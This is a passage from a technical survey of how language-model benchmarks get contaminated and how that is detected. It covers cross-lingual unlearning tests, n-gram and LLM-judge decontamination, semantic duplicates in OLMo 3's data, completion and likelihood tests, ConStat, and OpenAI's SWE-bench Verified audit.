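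Lizzo and Heck report that most removal methods fail outside the language of unlearning. But on Llama 3, none of the six methods they compared with UNLEARN passed even in English, so their failures in other languages are weak evidence that unlearning doesn't carry over between languages. Unlearning in several languages together helped. On Llama 4, the p-value for native-script Hindi rose from 0.085 after unlearning in the best single other language or script to 0.123 after unlearning in all of them.

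In October, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used the same results in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* to argue that a benchmark should state which forms of a question it has tested. The argument is sound, but their paper isn't independent evidence for the effect of script.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is the language in which the models learned the facts. If a model learned them only in English, a question in Chinese also tests whether it can use them in Chinese, and its score may be low even before unlearning. If a model learned the same facts in Chinese, its score can fall further, but it may also keep the facts after unlearning in English, as the Qwen model did.

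The strength of the unlearning differed too. Xiang and colleagues removed 40 question-and-answer pairs with a low learning rate, so each training step changed the weights only slightly. Scores on the retain set hardly changed in languages other than the unlearned one. Shao and colleagues removed 500 facts with a learning rate two to ten times as high. Four of their six methods largely spared the related facts in the unlearned language, but all six damaged them in the other languages. This damage is probably much of the reason forgetting seemed to carry over so well in their experiment.

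The methods of comparison also differ, so a score of 10 from the entailment model, a ROUGE-L of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.10 cannot be compared with one another.

### What to check in each language

**The baseline.** The tester needs the original model's score in every language, and preferably the score of a model that never learned the facts. The share of the knowledge that remains is then

share remaining = (score after − never-taught score) / (score before − never-taught score)

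With the ten-language averages in place of the English baselines, this gives (0.519 − 0.208) / (0.766 − 0.208), or about 56%, for the English questions after GradDiff in Bengali. If the two baselines are nearly equal, as they may be for the English-taught model in Chinese, the tester should report that the test is inconclusive in that language. The tester also needs scores in every language on the facts the model should retain.

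A model that fails on a mistranslated question may appear to have forgotten the fact, and even a small change in translation can alter which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" becoming "where", which makes a country an acceptable answer. They had one model translate the questions and then translate them back into English without seeing the originals. A different model checked the results, and human reviewers found no errors in a sample of 2,000. In Lizzo and Heck's translation of TOFU, reviewers accepted 99.25% of the Italian items but only 93.25% of those in pinyin.

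A comparator that is accurate in English may not be accurate in other languages. Xiang and colleagues had people check their entailment model on 50 answers per language, and agreement ranged from 85% in Russian to 93% in Chinese. With so few answers, the differences between languages could be due to chance. On the same answers, ROUGE-L matched people's judgments only 62–68% of the time in the three languages tested, while a GPT-5 judge matched them 94–96% of the time.

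Shao and colleagues left the LLM judge out of their main comparison because its strictness might vary by language. Hwang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by translating every reply into English before judging it, but a translation error can make it seem that the model has forgotten a fact it answered correctly. The validation sample should also include correct replies in the wrong language. A model may disclose the fact by answering a German question in English, and ROUGE-L would give that answer almost no credit against a German reference.

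## Searching training data for benchmark questions

Developers usually search the training text for benchmark questions before training starts, so that they can remove the documents that match. They call this decontamination. (The next section covers tests for people who don't have access to the text.)

### How the string search works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Normalize both texts, for example by ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
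2. Cut each benchmark question into n-grams.
3. Store the n-grams in an index, so that a program can look up any run of words at once.
4. Go through the training data and score every document that shares runs with a question.
5. Remove the documents whose score reaches a threshold.

Normalization has to suit the language. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, treats variant forms of the letters alef and ya as the same letter and ignores vowel marks and the stroke that stretches a word. Based on this search, the developers removed 3,272 samples from 33 fine-tuning data sets.

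The length of the runs affects which errors the search makes. For example, the question "A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?" has 15 words and therefore eight runs of eight words. All eight runs include "12", so a copy with "twelve" instead shares none of them. The same question about 9 boxes shares six of the eight runs, or 75%, although its answer is different. Shorter runs would detect the copy with "twelve" but would also match more unrelated text.

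*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers have disclosed about decontamination for nine model releases. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020 and later looked for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4. Anthropic combined exact and substring matching with 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), one of the newest models in the survey. Every method developers named compares strings. Google mentions a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't describe it. Spiesberger and colleagues add that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to older documents.

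Some developers of open models disclose more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on six open models, describes a search of training documents for runs of eight tokens from benchmark questions. When the program finds one, it extends the match token by token and calculates a score. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The K2 Team removes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

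The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so anyone who tests the models on one of the others can't assume the data are clean. The main count is 88,625 removed documents. At most 0.026% of the documents in any data set were contaminated, and MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches.

About 87% of the matches were nearly exact copies, scoring 0.95 or higher. The team says that its search will not find paraphrased or translated questions, so reworded copies may still be common. This limitation probably matters more than it did for GPT-3, because language models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, and such synthetic text can easily restate a benchmark question in new words.

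### Searching for the same problem in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues searched OLMo 3's published training data for semantic duplicates of test items. They treat a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem also counts. They call training on such duplicates soft contamination.

They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, including all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. For each test question, they took 100 of the most similar items from each of five data sets. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, classified every pair of question and item, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

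The search found at least one duplicate for each of the 257 test questions in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and for 76% of 468 competition problems from the website CodeForces. The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs. The table shows the share of pairs each method removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
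| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may understate how well string filters work on raw data, since the OLMo team had already filtered this text and may have removed the easiest copies. Much also depends on the definition of a duplicate. When an LLM sorted a large sample of the pairs by type, most turned out not to be the same problem in different words:

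| Training item compared with the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem, another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same problem, another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

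The first four rows make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. String filters aren't meant to catch the rest. But even if every pair the combined filters removed came from those four rows, they would have caught only about 40% of the CodeForces pairs in those rows and 2% of the MBPP pairs. The argument against string matching therefore holds even under a much narrower definition.

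#### How far to trust the 76%

Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and their judge tends to miss duplicates. On 190 pairs labeled by people, the judge recognized at least 96% of those labeled as the same problem, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the training item was a more general problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

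False alarms could inflate the CodeForces figure. Each problem had up to 500 candidates, and one confirmed match was enough to count the problem as having a duplicate. If the two judges together wrongly confirmed 0.3% of non-duplicates, about 78% of the problems would have a match by chance, and a check on 190 pairs can't rule out an error rate that low. A safer figure is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate, which is far more than such errors would produce. The MBPP result is also secure, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

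The search also found that OLMo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the OLMo team had reported a score. An exact string search for those puzzles would have found the copies, but the team had not run one. The team has since fixed the error.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark (the seen half) and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They made semantic duplicates by rewriting the questions and, for MBPP, the solutions. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from trees of facts, they generated new stories from the original trees. They also trained models on the non-duplicate corpus items whose embeddings were most similar to those of the benchmark questions,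 and they tested each model on a related control benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
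| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Training on half of the MuSR mysteries improved performance on the other half just as much as on the half used for training, while the control score hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at related tasks. They infer from the results for similar non-duplicates that a shared topic is not enough to produce the gain.

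That inference is weaker than it looks for MuSR. The OLMo data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, and the highest embedding similarity was only about 0.4. A better comparison would train on new mysteries from MuSR's generator, which would have the same format but duplicate no test item. If that also raised the score by 20 points, the cause would be practice with the format. The control is also weak, because OLMo 3 scored only slightly above chance on it before any training.

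Some of the gain also came from the answers OLMo 3 was trained on. Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 92% on MuSR, wrote the reasoning in them. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it, OLMo 3 scored about 82% instead of 86–87%.

#### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A second experiment used fewer duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that 4 in 10,000 training items are duplicates of any given test question. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. Another version contained exact copies instead, and a clean version had neither. These are the accuracies, in percent, after ten passes through the data:

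| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. The effect was statistically significant in all three models. For OLMo 3, however, it was absent after five passes, and part of the final gap came from a decline in the model trained on clean data.

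Calling the rate "realistic" is generous. It comes from MBPP, whose tasks are common beginners' exercises, and the OLMo data contained no duplicates of MuSR. If the rate held for each of MBPP's 257 questions, and no training item duplicated more than one of them, a tenth of all training items would be MBPP duplicates.

The clean OLMo model did no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy because each mystery has two suspects. OLMo seems to have learned from the duplicates how to approach this kind of story.

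Exact copies raised scores on the copied questions 24 to 34 points above those on the unseen half, whereas the gap with semantic duplicates was only 3 to 7 points. A string search therefore targets the duplicates that distort a score most directly, though it misses most of the others.

### Where contamination ends and learning begins

One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The search matched it with a training item about finding the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same standard algorithm solves both. Many programming courses teach that algorithm, so under this definition their teaching material would count as contamination.

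A training item can also meet the definition without containing a correct solution. Another match is a function that computes the volume of a sphere, written in C or a closely related language. It divides the integer 4 by 3, which gives 1 in that language, so its result is a quarter too small. The function would fail a test of functional equivalence, but it matched because the judge compared the tasks, not the code.

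The MBPP experiment makes it even harder to call every gain contamination. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger rise than on MBPP itself. Training on exact copies of MBPP produced no such rise. The duplicates were new solutions with an explanatory comment above each line, so they may have improved the model's Python skills in general. Some could also resemble HumanEval tasks, since both benchmarks consist of short, common exercises. In either case, the gain extended beyond MBPP, so it was not shallow in the researchers' sense.

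Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that developers may no longer care whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can include all common tasks in its training. They accept this goal as valid but say developers should state openly that they no longer separate training and test data. They also doubt that interpolating between familiar examples, even when done well, is as useful in practice as handling something new. They regard the gains as real, but as a mixture of general ability and practice on the test.

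How much training on related material is acceptable depends on the claim being tested. Training on common algorithms doesn't undermine the claim that a model can write short Python functions, but it weakens the evidence that the model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a related control benchmark alongside each target benchmark, and choose a control on which the model scores well above chance. They also recommend benchmarks with a constant supply of new questions. New questions would expose a model that had memorized the old ones, but on MuSR, scores improved as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. The model's score would therefore probably have been just as inflated on new mysteries of the same type.

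### Translated copies

Machine translation can add dozens of copies of a benchmark question to training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens of training text. If one of those documents contains an exam question and its answer, the training text may contain both in 36 more languages, and a search for the English question would probably match none of the translations.

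Idahl and colleagues released the collection without decontaminating it because they considered the risk low. They also trained models with and without n-gram decontamination of the English source, and concluded that contamination doesn't explain their models' good benchmark results. This comparison can detect the effect of questions that appear nearly word for word in the English documents, but not the effect of paraphrased questions, which would have passed the filter and then been translated.

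Every translation in the collection carries the identifier of its source document, which makes many of the translated copies easy to find. A developer can search the English text for an English benchmark and delete all translations of each match. String matching is adequate here because the search uses the text from before translation changed its wording. This method wouldn't help with ordinary web pages that somebody translated without recording the source.

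Translations were only 1.0–1.6% of the duplicate pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, but other data may contain more. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports searching the fine-tuning data for its latest open models and finding several problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, in Chinese. Some versions also asked for a value calculated from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Prompts from a chat benchmark appeared in seven other languages, sometimes with different numbers.

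### Using a shortlist and an LLM judge

NVIDIA found these copies by having a language model compare the texts. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, credits Yang and colleagues with showing in 2023 that paraphrases and translations get past string filters, and with proposing a detector that also uses a language model. Their detector found previously unnoticed overlap in several widely used training collections.

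A judge can't read every pair of training item and test question, so NVIDIA's procedure narrows down the pairs first:

1. A program takes the user's message or the task prompt from each training sample and removes standard text that occurs throughout the data set.
2. It calculates the share of the benchmark question's 8-grams and 13-grams that occur in the sample.
3. It cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes and records the highest embedding similarity between any two windows. A short copy inside a long sample can therefore still stand out.
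4. For each benchmark question, it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score and the top two on each measure separately. It drops any pair with an n-gram overlap below 0.5 and an embedding similarity below 0.75.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each remaining pair, gives a one-sentence reason, chooses a label, and rates from 0 to 4 how important it is to remove the sample.
6. NVIDIA removes the sample if any of its pairs has a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3.

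Four of the six labels count as contaminating: direct copies, paraphrases, training problems whose solution gives away the benchmark's answer, and problems that require the same method with different details or numbers. The other two are for texts that share only a topic or format, and for unrelated texts.

Separating the label from the severity helps with borderline cases. An earlier section did not settle whether a training question about credit periods of 45 and 90 days duplicates an exam question about 30 and 60 days. This judge could label the training question as the same method but give it a severity of 2, so the sample would stay in the data. The developer can change the threshold without redefining contamination.

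NVIDIA checked its data against 30 benchmarks. It found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 and for 1,254 questions in MMLU-Pro, but none for eight benchmarks, most of them recent.

#### How well the procedure finds altered copies

Real training data come without correct labels, so NVIDIA made its own test cases. It used a program or a language model to alter every question from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, in 13 ways, at four strengths each. Terminal-Bench consists of long tasks for agents that work on a command line, and GPQA Diamond contains short, graduate-level science questions. Questions from other benchmarks in the same fields served as non-matches. The table shows the share of altered copies that at least one of the three measures (n-gram overlap, embedding similarity and the judge) matched to the right source.

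| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the middle of the question kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of all altered copies, embedding similarity found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. Detection rates for recognizable copies are probably higher, because the test counts an undetected copy as a miss even if the alteration has made its source impossible to identify.

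Across both benchmarks, the judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 non-matches. These were fairly easy to recognize as non-matches, because two questions from different exams rarely ask for the same thing. The test doesn't show how often the judge would remove a legitimate exercise that differs from a benchmark question only in its numbers.

The procedure also leaves copies in the data when a question has more of them than the shortlist has places. Spiesberger and colleagues had to look well beyond the closest match to find duplicates for most of the CodeForces problems. Searching again after each round of removals would catch some of the remaining copies. The procedure compares only the problem statements, so it can also miss a sample that contains a benchmark answer without its question.

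### What a removal rule costs

NVIDIA doesn't report how much computing its search took, but it limits the number of judge calls by allowing at most 24 candidates per question. Searching a data set for MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions would therefore take at most about 289,000 calls, however large the data set. The time needed for embedding, however, grows with the data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors to embed 260 gigabytes, and embedding all of the pretraining data instead of 1% would have taken roughly a hundred times as long. That is probably one reason why the K2 Team searched its pretraining data with n-grams, while NVIDIA describes using the judge only on data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

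Removing flagged items can also discard useful training data. Xin measured this loss using six benchmarks and 16 open collections of mathematics problems, which contain about 1.67 million items in total. Two reviewers independently labeled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing any scores. The table shows how several removal rules performed on 146 of these pairs, which came from collections and test questions that Xin had set aside for this purpose. Precision is the estimated share of flagged pairs that were real matches, and recall is the share of real matches that the rule flagged. The last column is the number of items each rule would remove from the full data.

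| Removal rule | Precision | Recall | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match after normalization | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or high n-gram or word overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
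| Exact match or LLM judge, with fixed thresholds for unjudged pairs | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The rule with the judge did best by a wide margin and removed less than a tenth as much as the loosest embedding rule. A later section explains why similar embeddings don't guarantee the same content. The judge rule's recall is less certain than it appears in the table, because Xin could count only matches that the preliminary search found.

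String overlap missed most real matches, and its precision on the other 448 reviewed pairs was only 18%. Many mathematics problems follow a template, so two of them can share long runs of words but have different numbers and answers, like the two questions about pencils.

Xin also reviewed every candidate match for 80 training items. The loosest embedding rule would have removed 59 of the items, 52 of them by mistake. The rule with the judge would have removed six, with no confirmed mistakes and one unclear case, but six items are too few to estimate its error rate.

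These error rates depend on the definition of a match. Xin's reviewers didn't count a problem as contamination if it used the same scenario with different numbers. NVIDIA's judge can label such a problem as contaminating, and Spiesberger and colleagues would count it if learning to solve it were enough to solve the test question. Under either definition, some of Xin's false removals would be correct. Removing too much may also do little harm, since even the loosest rule removed only 0.96% of the items. Xin didn't train any models on the filtered data, so the study doesn't show whether losing those items would make a model worse at mathematics.

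## Testing for contamination without the training data

Most companies keep their training data private, so outsiders who suspect contamination can only test the model itself. Anyone who can chat with a model can ask it to complete benchmark questions, or compare its scores on old and new questions. Likelihood and ordering tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services provide only in part or not at all.

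### Asking the model to complete a question

A completion test gives a model the beginning of a benchmark question and checks whether it produces the rest, as an extraction test for memorization does with training text. The best evidence of contamination is that the model reproduces arbitrary details. If it continues "A shop sells pencils in" with "boxes of 12. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?", it has probably seen the question.

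Some tests give the model only the benchmark's name and check whether it can recreate the questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites research in which some models could. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out that these tests work only if the name leaked together with the questions. A model that trained on a rephrased question is unlikely to produce the original wording, so a completion test will usually miss this contamination.

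#### The SWE-bench Verified audit

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that most leading developers used. Completion evidence contributed to the decision, which OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark has 500 tasks based on bug reports from public Python projects. A model must change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. Each task also has a gold patch, the fix that the project's programmers wrote.

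OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and the version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task:

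1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to make the other model reveal details of the task.
3. After each turn, a judge model noted how much new information about the task the reply contained, and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong".
4. In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.
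5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong cases that the company published.

All three models reproduced parts of a gold patch or a task description almost word for word. The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model wrote out the exact correction and its line number when given only the task's ID, which contains no information about the bug.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 had a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Much of the two-line patch follows from that hint, although the check for a missing password does not. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code verbatim, but the gold patch deleted those lines. They were therefore already in the project's public code, and the model could have memorized them without seeing the fix.

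OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks had strong evidence of contamination. It also ran its contamination check on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases and no complete gold patch. This makes it less likely that the questioning itself produced the matches.

Contamination was one of two reasons for the decision. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and so rejected correct solutions. A model that has memorized the gold patch can reproduce the name, so such tests increase the advantage that contamination gives.

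Even if the audit had found nothing, the models could still have learned the fixes in another form, such as a discussion of the bug or a rewritten patch. The judge could credit paraphrased details, but the published evidence was nearly all verbatim. Text similarity can miss a rewritten patch, as it missed most of the functional copies that Meeus and colleagues found. A model might also have learned a fix but not output it within 15 turns.

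A benchmark with little contamination can still be unsound. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a review suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Measuring how familiar the text is

A likelihood test doesn't require the model to write anything. It has three steps:

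1. The tester feeds the published question to the model and records the probability of each token.
2. A formula combines the probabilities into one score. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability, which is low for familiar text. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens, because a text the model has seen should contain few surprises. A variant, Min-K%++, normalizes the probabilities first.
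3. The tester compares the score with scores for similar questions that the model can't have seen.

The question about pencils has 15 words, so with k = 20 and each word counted as one token, Min-K% uses the three least probable words. Suppose these are "pencils", "12" and "7". A model that hadn't seen the question might give them probabilities of 2%, 5% and 5%, for a score of −3.3. A model that had memorized it might give them probabilities of 40%, 50% and 50%, for a score of −0.8. Training on a version with "twelve" instead of "12" would raise the probability of "12" less than training on the original wording.

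The third step causes many false results. If the suspect questions are older than the comparison questions, their topics and style may differ. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that a classifier can tell the two groups apart without querying the model, so a high AUC is not evidence of memorization.

#### How strongly a paraphrase registers

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, measured how the form of the leaked text affects the loss. They trained a small model, Pythia 160M, on four copies of each question from a set in the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. They calculated the difference between its loss on the original questions and its loss on unseen ones, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model, which had trained on neither. The table gives the effect relative to the spread of scores in the clean model.

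| What the model trained on | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Same words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The likelihood test responded to paraphrases, probably because they keep the answer and some of the vocabulary, but it responded less strongly than to exact copies. The comparison is approximate because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed a quality check. Training on the answers alone had no detectable effect.

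A weaker effect means that the tester needs more questions. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the approximate number is

questions needed = (2.486 / (α × e))²

where α is the share of the benchmark that leaked and e is the strength of the effect. If 20% of the questions leaked and the tester has plenty of unseen questions for comparison, the formula gives about 150 for exact copies and 315 for paraphrases. If only 5% leaked, even exact copies require about 2,400, which is more than many benchmarks contain. The formula is also optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues tried it on other data, it gave only 54–86% of the number they actually needed. A report of "no evidence of contamination" therefore means little unless it also states how much contamination the test could have detected.

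### Looking for the published order

Benchmark files list their questions in a particular order, and a model trained on the file may have learned that order. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole list in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation. If the published order is more probable than each of 99 random orders, the chance of this happening without contamination is 1 in 100. This holds only if the published order is arbitrary, rather than sorted by something like topic or difficulty.

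This test has the advantage of not needing unseen questions for comparison, but it can detect contamination only if the order of the questions leaked along with them. It will miss questions that reached the training data one at a time from separate web pages, whether or not their wording changed. A rephrased copy of the whole file could in principle still be detected if it kept the order.

### Comparing scores on old and new questions

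The remaining tests check whether contamination has raised the score. If a model does well on a benchmark because it was trained on the questions, it should do worse on comparable questions it hasn't seen.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created GSM1k to test for contamination. It contains 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public benchmark of mathematical word problems. People wrote all of them without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

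Models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops did more than recall memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The drops are evidence of contamination only if GSM1k is no harder than GSM8k, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets in several ways. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. This suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, but with 14 people solving about four problems each, the comparison can't rule out a small difference in either direction. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training predates GSM8k, had similar scores on both sets, but such weak models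 probably solve few problems from either. More convincingly, several Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

A drop also doesn't show that the test questions themselves were in the training data. Models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the model version that scored best on it.

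#### Splitting a drop between difficulty and contamination

Rewording the old questions is cheaper than writing new ones, but it can make them harder. Suppose that a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and 68% of the reworded ones. The tester gives both sets to a control model of similar ability that can't have seen either, perhaps because its training ended before the benchmark appeared:

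| | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Control model | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The control model's drop suggests that 5 of the 12 points come from added difficulty. The other 7 may come from contamination. With 1,000 questions in each set, the margin of error on those 7 points is about 5.5, so some of the effect is probably real. With 200 questions in each set, the margin is about 12, so the result is inconclusive.

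If there is no suitable control model, people can rate the difficulty of the questions. Suppose they rate 60% of the original questions as easy, but only 40% of the reworded ones. The model under test answers 83% of the easy reworded questions and 58% of the hard ones, so it scores 68% overall (0.4 × 83 + 0.6 × 58). If 60% of the reworded questions had been easy, it would have scored 73% (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 58). Difficulty again accounts for 5 points, and 7 remain unexplained.

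Rewording can also raise scores. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models were given several altered versions of each question together, each with details deleted, rewritten or obscured by irrelevant text. Many models scored higher than they did with one faithful copy, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that the fragments helped the models recall the benchmark. But they used only 100 questions, so a gain of a few points could be chance. Seeing several versions together may also make a question clearer, which could raise scores without any recall.

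#### ConStat

ConStat replaces the single control model with many. The main experiments used 20 reference models and a simulated one that guesses at random:

1. The tester chooses a comparison set, which can be the original questions rephrased, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task.
2. All the reference models answer both the original benchmark and the comparison set.
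3. A curve fitted to their scores predicts the original score that should go with any comparison score.
4. The estimated contamination is the tested model's actual score on the original benchmark minus the predicted one.
5. The program repeats the calculation with random samples of the questions and reference models, to check whether the difference could be chance.

Dekoninck and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60% on the comparison set. The curve predicts a score of 37% on the original benchmark, which is harder, but the model scores 72%. The estimated effect of contamination is therefore 35 points, whereas subtracting the comparison score from the benchmark score would give only 12. If some reference models are contaminated too, the test will underestimate the effect.

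### Which tests register a rephrased question

Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on benchmark questions. Of the 61 models they analyzed, 46 had trained on the original questions and 15 on rephrased ones. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of detected models:

| Test | Trained on originals (46) | Trained on rephrased questions (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 36 | 5 |
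| Min-K% | 39 | 4 |
| Likelihood relative to a reference model | 35 | 7 |
| Likelihood test with a preset threshold | 10 | 0 |
| ConStat with rephrased questions | 41 | – |
| ConStat with new questions | at least 45 | at least 14 |

Detectors that rely on the original text can therefore miss models trained on reworded questions. The first three tests missed more than half of the models in the last column, even though the researchers set the thresholds using questions known to be clean, which outsiders seldom have.

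ConStat's result depends on the comparison set. A model that has learned from rephrased questions also does well on other rephrasings, so its score drops little or not at all when the comparison set consists of rephrased questions. On GSM8k, ConStat with this kind of comparison set missed every model that had trained on rephrased questions. A comparison with new questions does detect the training, because knowing the answer to one problem doesn't provide the answer to another.

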